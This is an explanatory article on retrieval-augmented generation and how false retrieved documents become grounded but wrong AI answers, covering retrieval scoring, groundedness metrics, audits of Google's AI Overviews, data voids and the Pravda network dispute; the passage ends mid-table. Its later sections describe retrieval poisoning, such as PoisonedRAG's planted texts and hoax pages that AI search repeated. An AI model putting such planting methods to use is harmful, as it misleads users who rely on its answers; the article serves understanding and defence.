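# Retrieval-augmented generation and misinformation inherited from retrieved documents

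## How a retrieval-augmented system answers a question

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question in two stages. A search component, the retriever, finds documents that match the question, and a language model then writes an answer with those documents in its input. The documents come from a corpus, such as a company archive, a medical library or the open web. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. By 2026 RAG had become the default way to adapt a model to knowledge missing from its training, according to the review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Examples include chatbots that consult a product manual and the AI summaries that search engines show above their results.

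### Memory and context

A language model learns facts during training and stores them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These stored facts are the model's parametric knowledge, or memory for short. An answer the model gives from memory, with no documents supplied, is its closed-book answer. The model can also draw facts from its context, which is all the text it reads when it answers, including the question, any instructions and the retrieved documents. Reading the context does not change the weights.

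In an invented example, the Kellmere Bridge opened in 1932. That date appeared in a language model's training data, and the model's closed-book answer to "When did the Kellmere Bridge open?" is 1932. One page on a local-history website gives the year as 1937.

The model can answer this question without documents, but retrieval is useful for others. The model's training data ends at a fixed date and doesn't include a client's files or yesterday's news. When a model lacks a fact, it often generates a false one, and even when its answer is correct, it cannot point to the passage that supports it. Tang and colleagues add that the obvious alternative, training the model further on the missing material, requires access to the weights and can damage its existing abilities.

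Retrieval improved accuracy from the start. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the system built by Lewis and colleagues gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time with a 400-million-parameter generator. The best closed-book model in their comparison, with 11 billion parameters, did so 36.6% of the time. Later, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that a single retrieved paragraph significantly improved the performance of smaller models.

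Lewis and colleagues also tested whether new documents could update a system without new training. They listed 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, using a Wikipedia snapshot from each date. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 snapshot, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 snapshot. When the snapshot and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The results show that the answers depended heavily on the corpus, but they are weak evidence about what happens when a document contradicts something the generator learned well in training, because the small generator may have been able to produce few of these names without retrieval.

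### Passages and the index

Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) divides the procedure into an offline phase for preparing the corpus and a run-time phase for retrieval and generation.

To prepare documents for retrieval, the system first cuts them into passages, also called chunks, because whole documents are too long to compare and to read. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words, each with its article's title in front. Cutting at a fixed length is fast and predictable, but it can split a thought between passages. Suppose the local-history page has 600 words and is cut into six passages, one of which contains the sentence "The Kellmere Bridge opened in 1937." If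 the page ends with a note that its dates come from a resident's recollections, that note is in a different passage, and the retriever may return the date without it.

The system then builds an index, a searchable record of every passage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends representing passages both by their exact words, which helps match names and numbers, and by their meaning, which helps match paraphrases. It also recommends keeping details such as timestamps and authorship. These could help someone judge a page's reliability, but the two standard scoring methods use only the text. The system has not checked any claims so far, so it indexes the page with the wrong year like any other.

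### Scoring measures relevance

The older scoring method counts shared words. Its standard formula is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive from a theory of how to rank documents by their probability of relevance. In a common form, the score of a passage p for a question q is

score(q, p) = Σ idf(w) · n(w, p) · (k + 1) / [ n(w, p) + k · (1 − b + b · |p| / L) ]

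The sum runs over the words w of the question. Here n(w, p) is the number of times w occurs in the passage p, |p| is the passage's length, and L is the average passage length. The weight idf(w) is higher for words that appear in fewer passages, so "Kellmere" adds a lot to the score and "the" adds almost nothing. The constant k controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls how much a passage's length lowers it.

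Changing 1937 to 1932 in the passage leaves every quantity in the formula the same, because the year is not one of the words in the question and the passage's length does not change. The true and false passages therefore get the same score.

Word counting fails when the question and passage use different words for the same thing. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", for which the useful passage mentions "the villain Sauron". They instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One network turns each passage into 768 numbers in advance, and a second does the same for the question when it arrives. The passage's score is the dot product of the two lists, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the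 results. During training, the networks learn to score a passage that contains the answer above passages that don't.

On Natural Questions, this method put a usable passage among the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. Karpukhin and colleagues counted a passage as usable if it contained a string of words that matched the answer. This measures how well a retriever finds answers already known to be correct, but not what it does with a page that answers the question wrongly.

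*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reverse a single claim in each document and leave the rest intact, which gave about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, two current embedding retrievers scored the original above the edited version in 58% and 56% of pairs, close to chance. BM25 did so in 84%. BM25 only counts words, so its lead cannot come from knowledge of which claim is true; presumably the edits removed some words that the queries contained. That advantage would vanish in the bridge example, where only the year differs.

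*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested a small embedding model on a harder choice, between a near-copy of a text with one fact altered (such as beryllium in place of magnesium) and a faithful rewrite in other words. The model placed the altered copy closer to the original in 99.58% of cases. This figure overstates the effect, because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals and the model's preference for the copy grew with that length. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) cautions more generally that naive tests confuse a change of meaning with a change of wording, because people usually reverse a statement by inserting or swapping a word but replace many words when they restate it. In that audit's factorial experiment, reversal moved the embedding more than restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

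Changing a fact in a text changes its embedding, but the difference can be small compared with the effect of topic and wording. For example, *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compares the medical phrases "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" in three embedding models and reports similarities between 0.80 and 0.96, where 1 means identical direction. A difference in score between two claims also does not show which one is true.

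Retrievers can rank a passage that doesn't answer the question above one that does. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that embedding retrievers favour passages that are short, mention relevant information early, repeat names or match the question's wording. When a decoy combined these features but lacked the answer, the retrievers chose the passage with the answer less than 10% of the time. Language models given the decoys that retrievers preferred did 34% worse than with no documents. The retrievers tested are older than those in current products, and the decoys were built to exploit their weaknesses, so these rates are weak evidence of how often retrievers fail in ordinary searches.

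Better relevance ranking does not keep out false documents and may let more of them in. In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021), a neural retriever outperformed BM25 on a clean corpus but was less resistant to fake passages that the researchers added. They suggest that as a retriever with no way to detect fakes gets better at finding relevant passages, it also gets better at finding fakes that look relevant. Checking for truth requires a separate component. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) describes an entry in a shared task for search researchers. The system ranked documents by relevance, then re-ranked the top results using separate estimates of credibility and misinformation, because running those estimates on the whole collection would have taken too much computation.

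Many systems use both word matching and embeddings, then merge the two rankings. A reranker, a slower model that typically reads the question and a passage together, may then reorder the best candidates. The sentence "The Kellmere Bridge opened in 1937" ranks high at each step because it names the bridge and gives a year. The system keeps only the top few passages.

### From passages to an answer

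The software next assembles a prompt, the text that goes into the model. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the software joins the top five passages in document order and gives them to GPT-5 with the instruction "Based on the following context, answer the question," followed by the question. This template has no field for who published a passage or when, and no instruction for the model to compare the passages with what it learned in training.

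Lewis and colleagues wrote the whole procedure as a single probability. For a question x, a possible answer y and retrieved passages z,

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over the top k passages (5 or 10 in their training runs). The first factor, p(z | x), is the retrieval probability, which grows with the dot product of the question's and the passage's embeddings. The second, p(y | x, z), is the probability that the model writes y after reading the question together with that passage. In one version a single passage supports the whole answer; in another the system takes the sum afresh for every word, so that different words can draw on different passages.

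Invented numbers can show how the formula applies to the bridge. Suppose the retriever returns the passage that gives 1937, with probability 0.6, and a passage about the steelwork that gives no date, with probability 0.4. Given the first passage, the model answers 1937 with probability 0.9 and the correct year, 1932, with probability 0.05. Given the second, it relies on what it learned in training and answers 1937 with probability 0.02 and 1932 with probability 0.8. The total for 1937 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.55, and the total for 1932 is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.35, so the system answers 1937. Even if the second passage had stated the correct year and raised the 0.8 to 0.9, the total for 1932 would have been only 0.39.

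No term in the formula represents the probability that a document is true. Truth still has an indirect influence, because Lewis and colleagues trained the system on questions with known answers, which would have weakened retrieval patterns that led to wrong answers. This training shapes the system's general tendencies but doesn't check whether a particular page is accurate. Most current systems drop the explicit sum and place all the passages in one prompt. The retrieval score then determines only which passages are included, and the model's processing of the prompt determines how much each one affects the answer.

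The system answers, "The Kellmere Bridge opened in 1937", perhaps with a link to the page. The answer is grounded, because a retrieved document supports it, but it is not factual, because it is false.

### Three places where an error can enter

The corpus may contain the error, as in the bridge example, where the page is wrong and the rest of the system works as designed. Lewis and colleagues conceded in their original paper that Wikipedia, or any other external source, "will probably never be entirely factual". They also considered it an advantage that people can read and edit the system's documents. Anyone who can edit the documents can therefore change the answers.

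Errors can also arise in retrieval. A correct page may rank sixth when the system keeps only five, or the retriever may return a page about a different bridge at Kellmere. Even the improved retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues found no usable passage in its top 20 results for about one in five questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

Errors can also occur in the last step, generation. The model may receive a page that correctly says 1932 and still write 1923, or it may report the year of a later widening as the year of opening. The model can also answer from memory when the search fails. The system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A score for the final answer alone cannot separate these cases, and Tang and colleagues warn that it combines errors from evidence the retriever never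 found with errors from evidence the model ignored.

### Search summaries and search agents

AI search summaries such as Google's AI Overviews apply the same sequence to the open web, with a search engine as the retriever. Nobody curates this corpus as a whole, and anyone with a website can add to it.

A search agent is a model that issues its own searches, reads pages and decides when it has enough to answer. In the basic pipeline, by contrast, a designer fixes the steps in advance, and a single search cannot recover from a badly worded query. Tang and colleagues trace the development from Self-RAG, in which the model marks whether it needs a search and grades the results, to Search-o1, which searches in the middle of its reasoning, and Search-R1, which learns when to search by trial and reward. After reading the 1937 page, an agent could look for a second source on the bridge. But each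 further search relies on the same kind of relevance scores and can go wrong in the same ways.

Some systems decide how much to search before they begin. Adaptive-RAG, another system in the review, uses a trained classifier to sort questions into those the model should answer directly, those that need one retrieval and those that need several. For the Kellmere Bridge, this choice could determine the answer, since the model gives 1932 when it answers directly and 1937 after one retrieval. A simpler method is to ask the model whether it already knows the answer, but Tang and colleagues note that models are poor at judging this.

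## Why an answer can be grounded and still false

As the bridge example showed, a claim can be grounded, meaning that the retrieved documents support it, without being factual, meaning true of the world. Much of the literature calls grounded claims faithful. Anyone can check whether "The Kellmere Bridge opened in 1937" is grounded by comparing it with the documents, but checking whether it is factual requires knowing something about the bridge.

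An answer can have either property without the other. The table gives one example of each combination, using the question "When did the bridge open?" The correct answer is 1932.

| Year in the retrieved passages | Answer | Grounded? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 1932 | Yes | Yes |
| 1937 | 1937 | Yes | No |
| None | 1932, from memory | No | Yes |
| 1932 | 1923 | No | No |

True but ungrounded statements are common enough to matter. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), an expert evaluation, scored the truth of each statement separately from the evidence cited for it. GPT-4o often wrote accurate statements even when the passage it cited was not directly relevant. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out that counting correct answers does not distinguish a model that used the supplied text from one that ignored it and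 happened to be right.

A citation is a link that the system displays with its answer, and it doesn't guarantee that the answer is grounded or true. The link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, or to no page at all. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) tested eight AI search tools with 1,600 queries, each of which gave an excerpt from a news article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Some of the links the tools returned were fabricated, and others led to copied versions of the articles. A model can also draw on a document that the system never links.

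### The argument from grounding to truth

The case for treating a grounded answer as a true one has two premises:

1. The answer follows from the documents.
2. The documents are true.

If both hold, the answer must be true. A grounding check tests only the first.

The wording of commercial tools can hide the fact that a grounded answer may be false. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that compares an answer with reference texts and returns a support score from 0 to 1. Perfect grounding requires the texts to entail every claim in full. In one example, the texts are two descriptions of the film *Titanic*. The answer correctly names James Cameron as director but adds that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The score is 0.54, because neither text supports the sentence about Pitt.

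The documentation calls the reference texts "facts" and describes the score as an indication of "overall accuracy". Both descriptions assume that the reference texts are true. If a developer supplied a text that named Brad Pitt as the film's star, the sentence about him would meet the definition of grounded.

In another example from the documentation, a reference text contains the sentence "Toronto is the capital of Ontario", with Wikipedia recorded as its author. The documentation counts as grounded both the claim that Wikipedia describes Toronto as the capital and the claim that Toronto is the capital. The first is about what a source says and needs only premise 1, while the second follows only on the assumption that Wikipedia is right. A system makes the same assumption about its source when it answers "The bridge opened in 1937" instead of "A local-history page gives 1937".

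### How a groundedness score works

*Ragas*, a 2023 paper by Es, James and colleagues, sets out an influential version of the automatic score. It defines an answer as faithful if its claims can be inferred from the context, and uses a language model to test this. Suppose the context contains the local-history passage with the wrong year and a passage about the bridge's steelwork, and the system answers, "The Kellmere Bridge is a steel bridge that opened in 1937."

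First, the language model splits the answer into short statements, here "The Kellmere Bridge is a steel bridge" and "The Kellmere Bridge opened in 1937". It then reads the statements together with the context and decides, with a brief explanation, whether the context supports each one. The score is

F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number the model judged to be supported. Both statements have support, so the false answer scores 2/2, or 1. If the system had used its memory and answered that the steel bridge opened in 1932, only the first statement would have had support, and the true answer would have scored 0.5. A developer who used this score to choose between the two answers would choose the false one.

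Es and colleagues designed the method for developers who have no correct answers to compare with, so it does not check answers against anything outside the context. To validate it, they had ChatGPT write two answers for each of 50 Wikipedia pages, one with access to the page's introduction and one without it, and human annotators chose the answer more faithful to the page. Ragas scores matched the annotators' choices in 95% of cases, compared with 72% when ChatGPT was asked to rate faithfulness from 0 to 10. The 95% is evidence that the score detects unsupported claims, at least when one of the two answers was written without the introduction. It is not evidence about whether the claims are true, because the annotators also judged only whether the page supported them.

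Some tools define faithfulness more loosely, as the absence of contradiction. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), systems with retrieval scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness, while a model with no documents scored 0.978 because its answers had no context to contradict. Under the Ragas definition, the same answers should score close to zero, because almost nothing can be inferred from an empty context. An advertised faithfulness of 0.9 may therefore mean different things for different products.

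The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes beside its table of metrics that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect context. Faithfulness scores are still useful for catching claims a model adds on its own, such as that Brad Pitt starred in *Titanic*.

### How much accuracy better grounding can add

A simple calculation separates the two premises. Let g be the share of answers that are grounded, s the share of grounded answers whose sources are right, and m the share of ungrounded answers that are right anyway. Then

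accuracy = g · s + (1 − g) · m

Suppose 90% of a system's answers are grounded, the sources behind them are right 95% of the time, and ungrounded answers are right 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 89.5%. Perfect grounding would raise it only to 95%, the accuracy of the sources.

| Share of all answers | 90% grounded | 100% grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded and true | 85.5% | 95% |
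| Ungrounded and true | 4% | 0% |
| Grounded and false | 4.5% | 5% |
| Ungrounded and false | 6% | 0% |

Errors fall from 10.5% of answers to 5%. A flawless grounding check could have flagged 6 of the original 10.5 percentage points, but it can flag none of the remaining 5, because a retrieved document supports each of those answers.

The calculation assumes that the newly grounded answers rest on sources as reliable as those behind the other grounded answers. That may be optimistic, since a model may have been answering without support where good documents were scarce. Grounding can also reduce accuracy. If only 30% of the available pages on a subject are right, a fully grounded system is right 30% of the time, and a model that answers from memory with 40% accuracy does better.

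### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

In an audit for the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi measured the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews separately from whether their linked sources supported them. It ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had switched the overviews from the Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Software captured each overview and the passages it linked to. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model to check whether the linked passages supported each claim.

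The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that the overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures mean that the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%, close to the 39% that Oumi gives for February.

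An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, even if it got something else wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions one that gave Dick Drago's age at death correctly but the date of death incorrectly. To count as fully supported, every claim in the overview had to be supported. A longer overview has more chances to fail that test, so part of the rise from 37% to 56% could reflect longer answers. Oumi also could not see what text Google had given the model, so an unsupported answer may have come from other parts of the linked pages or from pages with no link, rather than being invented. The audit measured whether the displayed citations support the answer, which is what matters to a reader who wants to check it.

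Google rejected the findings. Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that the study had "serious holes", that SimpleQA contains incorrect information, and that its questions do not resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google compiled. This answers the complaint about errors but not the one about realism. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that at least one AI model had already failed each SimpleQA question, which raises the error rate, and that nobody tested whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results. Oumi also sells tools for building models like its judge, and it reports checking that judge by hand on only a small sample, including 25 accurate overviews.

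WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, describes a university audit that used more ordinary searches. The researchers ran 55,393 searches on trending topics between March and April 2026, and 13.7% produced an overview. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages. About 89% of claims had support, 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could collect, and 4% contradicted the source. The researchers treat the combined 11% as an upper limit because they could not fully capture forum threads and videos, and some pages may have changed before collection.

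Oumi found support for only 67% of claims. The lower figure is unsurprising because Oumi used harder questions and compared claims with the linked fragments, while the university team used the pages' content. The results are closer for whole overviews. In the university audit, only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. Overviews contained roughly 13 claims each, so a modest failure rate per claim left most of them with at least one unsupported claim.

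The university audit also casts doubt on the Times article's widely repeated figure of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which seems to apply the 9% error rate to all of Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year. If only 13.7% of searches produce an overview, the same calculation gives about 7 million an hour, and it still assumes that people's searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

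Retrieval still seems to help overall. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company told the Times that AI Overviews are more accurate than the model alone. Oumi's 9% error rate is consistent with that. The 19-point difference is only a rough measure of the benefit, because the two figures come from separate tests. It is also a net figure. Accuracy could rise from 72% to 91% if, in every hundred questions, retrieval corrected 25 wrong answers and made 6 correct ones wrong, and neither test counted how often retrieval introduced an error.

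### Curated sources and misleading excerpts

Grounding does not establish the second premise, but operators can try to secure it by choosing which documents the system retrieves from. A hospital can restrict its system to current clinical guidelines, and a company can restrict its system to its own manuals. This raises the accuracy the system can reach. In the calculation above, perfect sources would raise accuracy from 89.5% to 94% with no improvement in grounding.

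An answer can misreport its sources even when they are reliable. The university researchers found that the sites cited in AI Overviews had higher average credibility scores than those on the first page of ordinary results for the same searches, yet many overviews contained claims those sites did not support. In Oumi's audit, one overview linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma among its inductees, but said there was no record of his induction. Another drew on the right tourism site for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river.

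A harder problem is that an answer can accurately repeat an accurate source and still leave the reader with a false belief. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens regularly with health questions. They ran 178 queries through Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, an AI search engine, then used GPT-4o to label the responses and spot-checked the labels by hand.

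Some of the queries concerned 13 diagnoses that are controversial in the medical literature. When the query was just the condition's name, both systems mentioned the controversy every time. When the query was about the condition's symptoms, Google's overviews mentioned it in 56% of cases and Perplexity in 69%. A list of symptoms may match its source line by line, but it implies that the condition is accepted.

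Other queries asked about the complications of 28 medical procedures. Only 4% of Google's responses and 5% of Perplexity's included statistics on how often complications occur, and 6% and 10% mentioned the procedure's benefits. The wording of a query also changed which pages were cited. The researchers asked both why a procedure was safe and why it was dangerous. Of all the different pages cited across the two answers, 16% appeared in both for Google and 31% for Perplexity.

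In one example, a user searched for whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer. The response stated, with a citation, that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. According to the source, however, the operation is no better at preventing recurrence than less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with specific mutations. The statement about patients' reasons is true and supported, but a patient could easily infer from it that the operation works better. The response could still get a perfect groundedness score, because the score tests the statements in an answer and not what a reader will conclude from them.

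One of the paper's examples is weaker than others. When asked whether antibiotics cause colon cancer, Google's system answered that they can slightly increase the risk, although the studies had found only an association. Wong and colleagues class this sentence as truthful but misleading. But "increase the risk" is a causal claim, which an association alone doesn't support, so a strict grounding check should reject it.

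The paper also considers the objection that systems should return what people ask for. Someone who searches for complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested context can be patronising. The paper's reply is that people tend to search for what they already believe, and one-sided answers reinforce it. The objection has some force for lists of complications but much less for disputed diagnoses, since a person who asks for the symptoms may not know that the diagnosis is disputed. The study measured how often the context was missing but not what patients came to believe or do, so it does not show whether the omissions caused harm.

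### Whether readers check the sources

Citations also let readers open the source and judge for themselves when the system cannot guarantee the second premise. The best evidence on how often they do comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which uses the browsing records of 900 US adults tracked for the Pew Research Center through March 2025. About 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on one of its cited sources. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of pages with an overview and 15% of pages without one, and ended their browsing session on 26% and 16%, respectively.

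The comparison is observational, and people may ask different kinds of questions when an overview appears, though the differences remained after controlling for the length and form of the query. The researchers also matched clicks against only the first three sources, and collected the overviews in April, after the searches. The true rate could therefore differ somewhat from 1%, but clicking on sources is still unlikely to be common.

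Search Engine Journal's *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* (2026) reports that in a consumer survey, 50% of people who use AI search every day click through to a cited source, compared with 14% of the least frequent users. These results seem to contradict the browsing study because the survey counts people rather than visits. Someone who opens one source in every hundred overviews could truthfully tell a survey that they click, but would contribute a rate of 1% to the browsing data.

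People do little checking even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Rates of hovering over or clicking on references stayed below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking, though 12 students are too few for precise rates. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave participants six questions; 82 people consulted sources outside the AI system for all six, and 63 did so for none. Participants used the links supplied by the system less, most commonly opening them for none of the questions.

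Effort does not reliably expose errors either. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, found that participants spent more time and clicked more on their first task when the answer came with references, but found no evidence that they noticed when those references were invalid. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) observed 22 people over 88 search sessions and found a correlation of only 0.03 between using a verification tactic and answering correctly. The sample was too small to detect a modest benefit, and people may verify more when a question is hard, which could also hide a benefit.

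A reader who does open the link mostly repeats the grounding check. For the Kellmere Bridge, the link leads to the local-history page, which gives 1937, so the false answer appears confirmed. Finding the mistake takes a second source that does not depend on the first. In a real case from the Times article, Google's overview answered that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. It linked to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported it the next day, but the overview did not link to the newspaper.

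## Where false documents come from and how often AI search repeats them

The local-history page misdates the Kellmere Bridge by honest mistake, because it relies on a resident's memory. Other false documents start as jokes, propaganda or text that a language model made up. Whether an AI search repeats any of them depends partly on what else it can find on the subject.

### Honest errors and jokes

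In May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews to the US public, one of them included advice to mix non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The advice apparently came from a joke in an eleven-year-old Reddit comment. Retrievers score documents by relevance, and the comment was relevant to the question because it was about cheese sliding off pizza. This early case doesn't indicate current error rates.

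Mistakes in respected outlets are harder to recognise. In June 2025, news outlets including Britain's *Telegraph* and Australia's News.com.au carried a claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux replied that its tracking data showed no flight entering Iranian airspace. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had given the *Telegraph* 75 points out of 100 and News.com.au the full 100. It reports that chatbots treated the widely repeated story as fact. A system that retrieved only from highly rated news sites could have made the same mistake.

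### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which few reliable documents exist, so a search returns mostly unreliable ones. Voids often form around breaking news that reporters haven't yet checked, and around details too obscure for any reliable source to have covered. A void makes a search more likely to return false documents that already exist. If the local-history page is the only one online that gives an opening date for the Kellmere Bridge, a search for that date can't return a more reliable source.

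In *The AI Slop Loop* (Search Engine Journal, 2026), Lily Ray, a specialist in search-engine optimisation (SEO, the craft of making pages rank highly), describes testing how little it takes for AI search to repeat a false claim. In January 2026 she published an AI-generated article on her blog about a Google ranking update that had never happened. The article claimed that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours AI Overviews presented the update as real and repeated the pizza detail, although her blog was the only source. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but noted that it did not match Google's formal communications.

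Ray's blog had a strong reputation on SEO, which may have helped. A BBC journalist tried the same thing on a personal site with few visitors, naming himself the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. Within a day, Google's Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Google responded that very few people would search for this, that data voids can lower the quality of results, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases.

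Two successful hoaxes show that a single page can be enough to get a false claim repeated when nothing contradicts it, but not how often hoaxes fail. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has looked for the pattern more broadly. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), his working paper finds that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

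### Pages planted for retrieval

Some publishers may create pages mainly for search engines and AI systems to find. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites produce no original content but republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, NewsGuard's researchers Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

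Attackers do not always need to plant so many documents. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that an attacker who adds five texts written for a particular question to a database of millions can make a RAG system give the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The researchers could add texts to the database directly, so their result does not show how easily an outsider can get a page into the top results of a commercial search engine.

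Propaganda can also reach AI answers without being aimed at them. Lawfare distinguishes LLM grooming, the deliberate attempt to corrupt AI systems, from the side effects of ordinary propaganda. In the second case, a story saturates fringe outlets, and AI systems that summarise those outlets reinforce it. Lawfare gives the Russian operation Storm-1516 as an example of these side effects.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

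Researchers disagree about whether the Pravda network has groomed chatbots or whether chatbots cite it only when they find nothing better. NewsGuard holds that the grooming is deliberate and that it works. Its March 2025 audit, as described by The Decoder, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had distributed between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers. Sadeghi and Blachez conclude that the network publishes to affect chatbots' answers, not to reach human readers.

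They also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The remark is evidence that he had this aim, but not that the operators of the Pravda sites shared it. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, had reached a similar view of the network, warning that the sites appeared to be aimed more at influencing chatbots than at persuading individuals.

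In NewsGuard's broader audit of August 2025, chatbots gave false information in 35% of responses, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that AI companies had meanwhile given their chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. NewsGuard blames the increase on bad actors who seed the web with disinformation, but The Decoder also reports that the share of questions the chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, so excluding refusals removes almost half of the increase. Correct rebuttals also rose, from about 51% of all responses to 65%.

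*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reported far fewer false answers and explained them differently. In April 2025, the researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 with 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three were about widely debunked claims, and five matched very specific claims in Pravda stories, such as details about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times from Manchester and four from Bern, which gave 416 responses.

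Only 21 responses, or 5%, supported the false claim. Thirty-four responses, or 8%, linked to Pravda sites, and the link supported a false claim in only four of them. Of these 34 responses, 20 answered the very specific prompts, 14 answered NewsGuard's prompts, and none answered the prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all types of prompt. They conclude that chatbots linked to Pravda sites because reliable coverage was missing.

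Of the 30 responses that linked to a Pravda site without supporting the claim, only one explicitly flagged the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one source among "conflicting reports".

The number of links may also be a poor measure of the network's influence. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 supporting answers, but Copilot produced almost all the links to Pravda. Since the network copies its stories from elsewhere, a chatbot can repeat one it found on another site. It can also use a page without linking to it, or repeat something it learned in training.

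The two sides disagree partly because they understand grooming differently. Alyukov and colleagues treat it mainly as an attempt to get false claims into training data, whereas Sadeghi and Blachez emphasise the pages that chatbots retrieve. Both explanations can also be true. Planted pages will succeed most in data voids, where reliable pages are scarce, so deliberate planting would also produce a concentration of links on obscure subjects. That concentration counts against the stronger claim that the network can displace good coverage of well-known subjects through volume alone.

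Several tests could separate the effect of the network's volume from the effect of missing coverage:

| Test | Result if volume matters most | Result if missing coverage matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Compare claims with equal reliable coverage but different numbers of Pravda copies | More copies bring more false answers | The number of copies makes little difference |
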